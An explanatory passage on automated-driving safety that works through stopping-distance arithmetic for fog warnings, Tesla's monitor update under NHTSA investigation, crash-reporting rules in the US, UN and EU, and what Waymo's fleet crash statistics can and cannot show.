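A late warning can be almost as bad as none. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s². The car travels 45 metres before braking starts and another 64 metres before it stops, for a total of 109 metres. If fog limits the cameras to 60 metres, a warning given when a stationary car comes into view is 49 metres too late. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible.

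Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would not have affected most of them. Three in nine is not the monitor's detection rate, because the nine crashes exclude cases in which a driver received a warning in time and avoided a crash.

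NHTSA has upgraded the investigation but has not ordered a recall. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July 2026, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common and asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise them and alert the driver. It also asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, though Tesla can answer only for the conditions it has found. NHTSA requested the material behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

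### Reporting duties

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. Waymo filed its required report on the Santa Monica crash five days after it happened, according to NHTSA (2026). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report.

The order covers only crashes, so it does not capture a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports. Much of the later evidence came from the school district's cameras on its buses, but few other triggering conditions are filmed by independent cameras.

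UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones, including potential safety gaps, to the approval authority. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 also requires in-service reports for fully automated vehicles. The UN has drawn up a wider regulation on automated driving systems that combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with monitoring and reporting in service.

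Gaps in a company's data can leave its reports incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from federal records with so many redactions.

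### Crash rates of whole fleets

Overall, the fleet data favour Waymo. The company claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

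A fleet can have a good average safety record and a serious problem in one kind of traffic. Suppose a fleet drives 5% of its distance on freeways and has injury crashes there at the same rate as human drivers. If it has 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on other roads, it could still have 82% fewer overall. Even if its freeway rate were twice the human rate, it would have 77% fewer overall.

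The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is also weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is harmless. If each incident had an independent 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 would still be 5%. California's regulator judged the repeated entries into zones with construction workers to be an imminent hazard without waiting for a collision.
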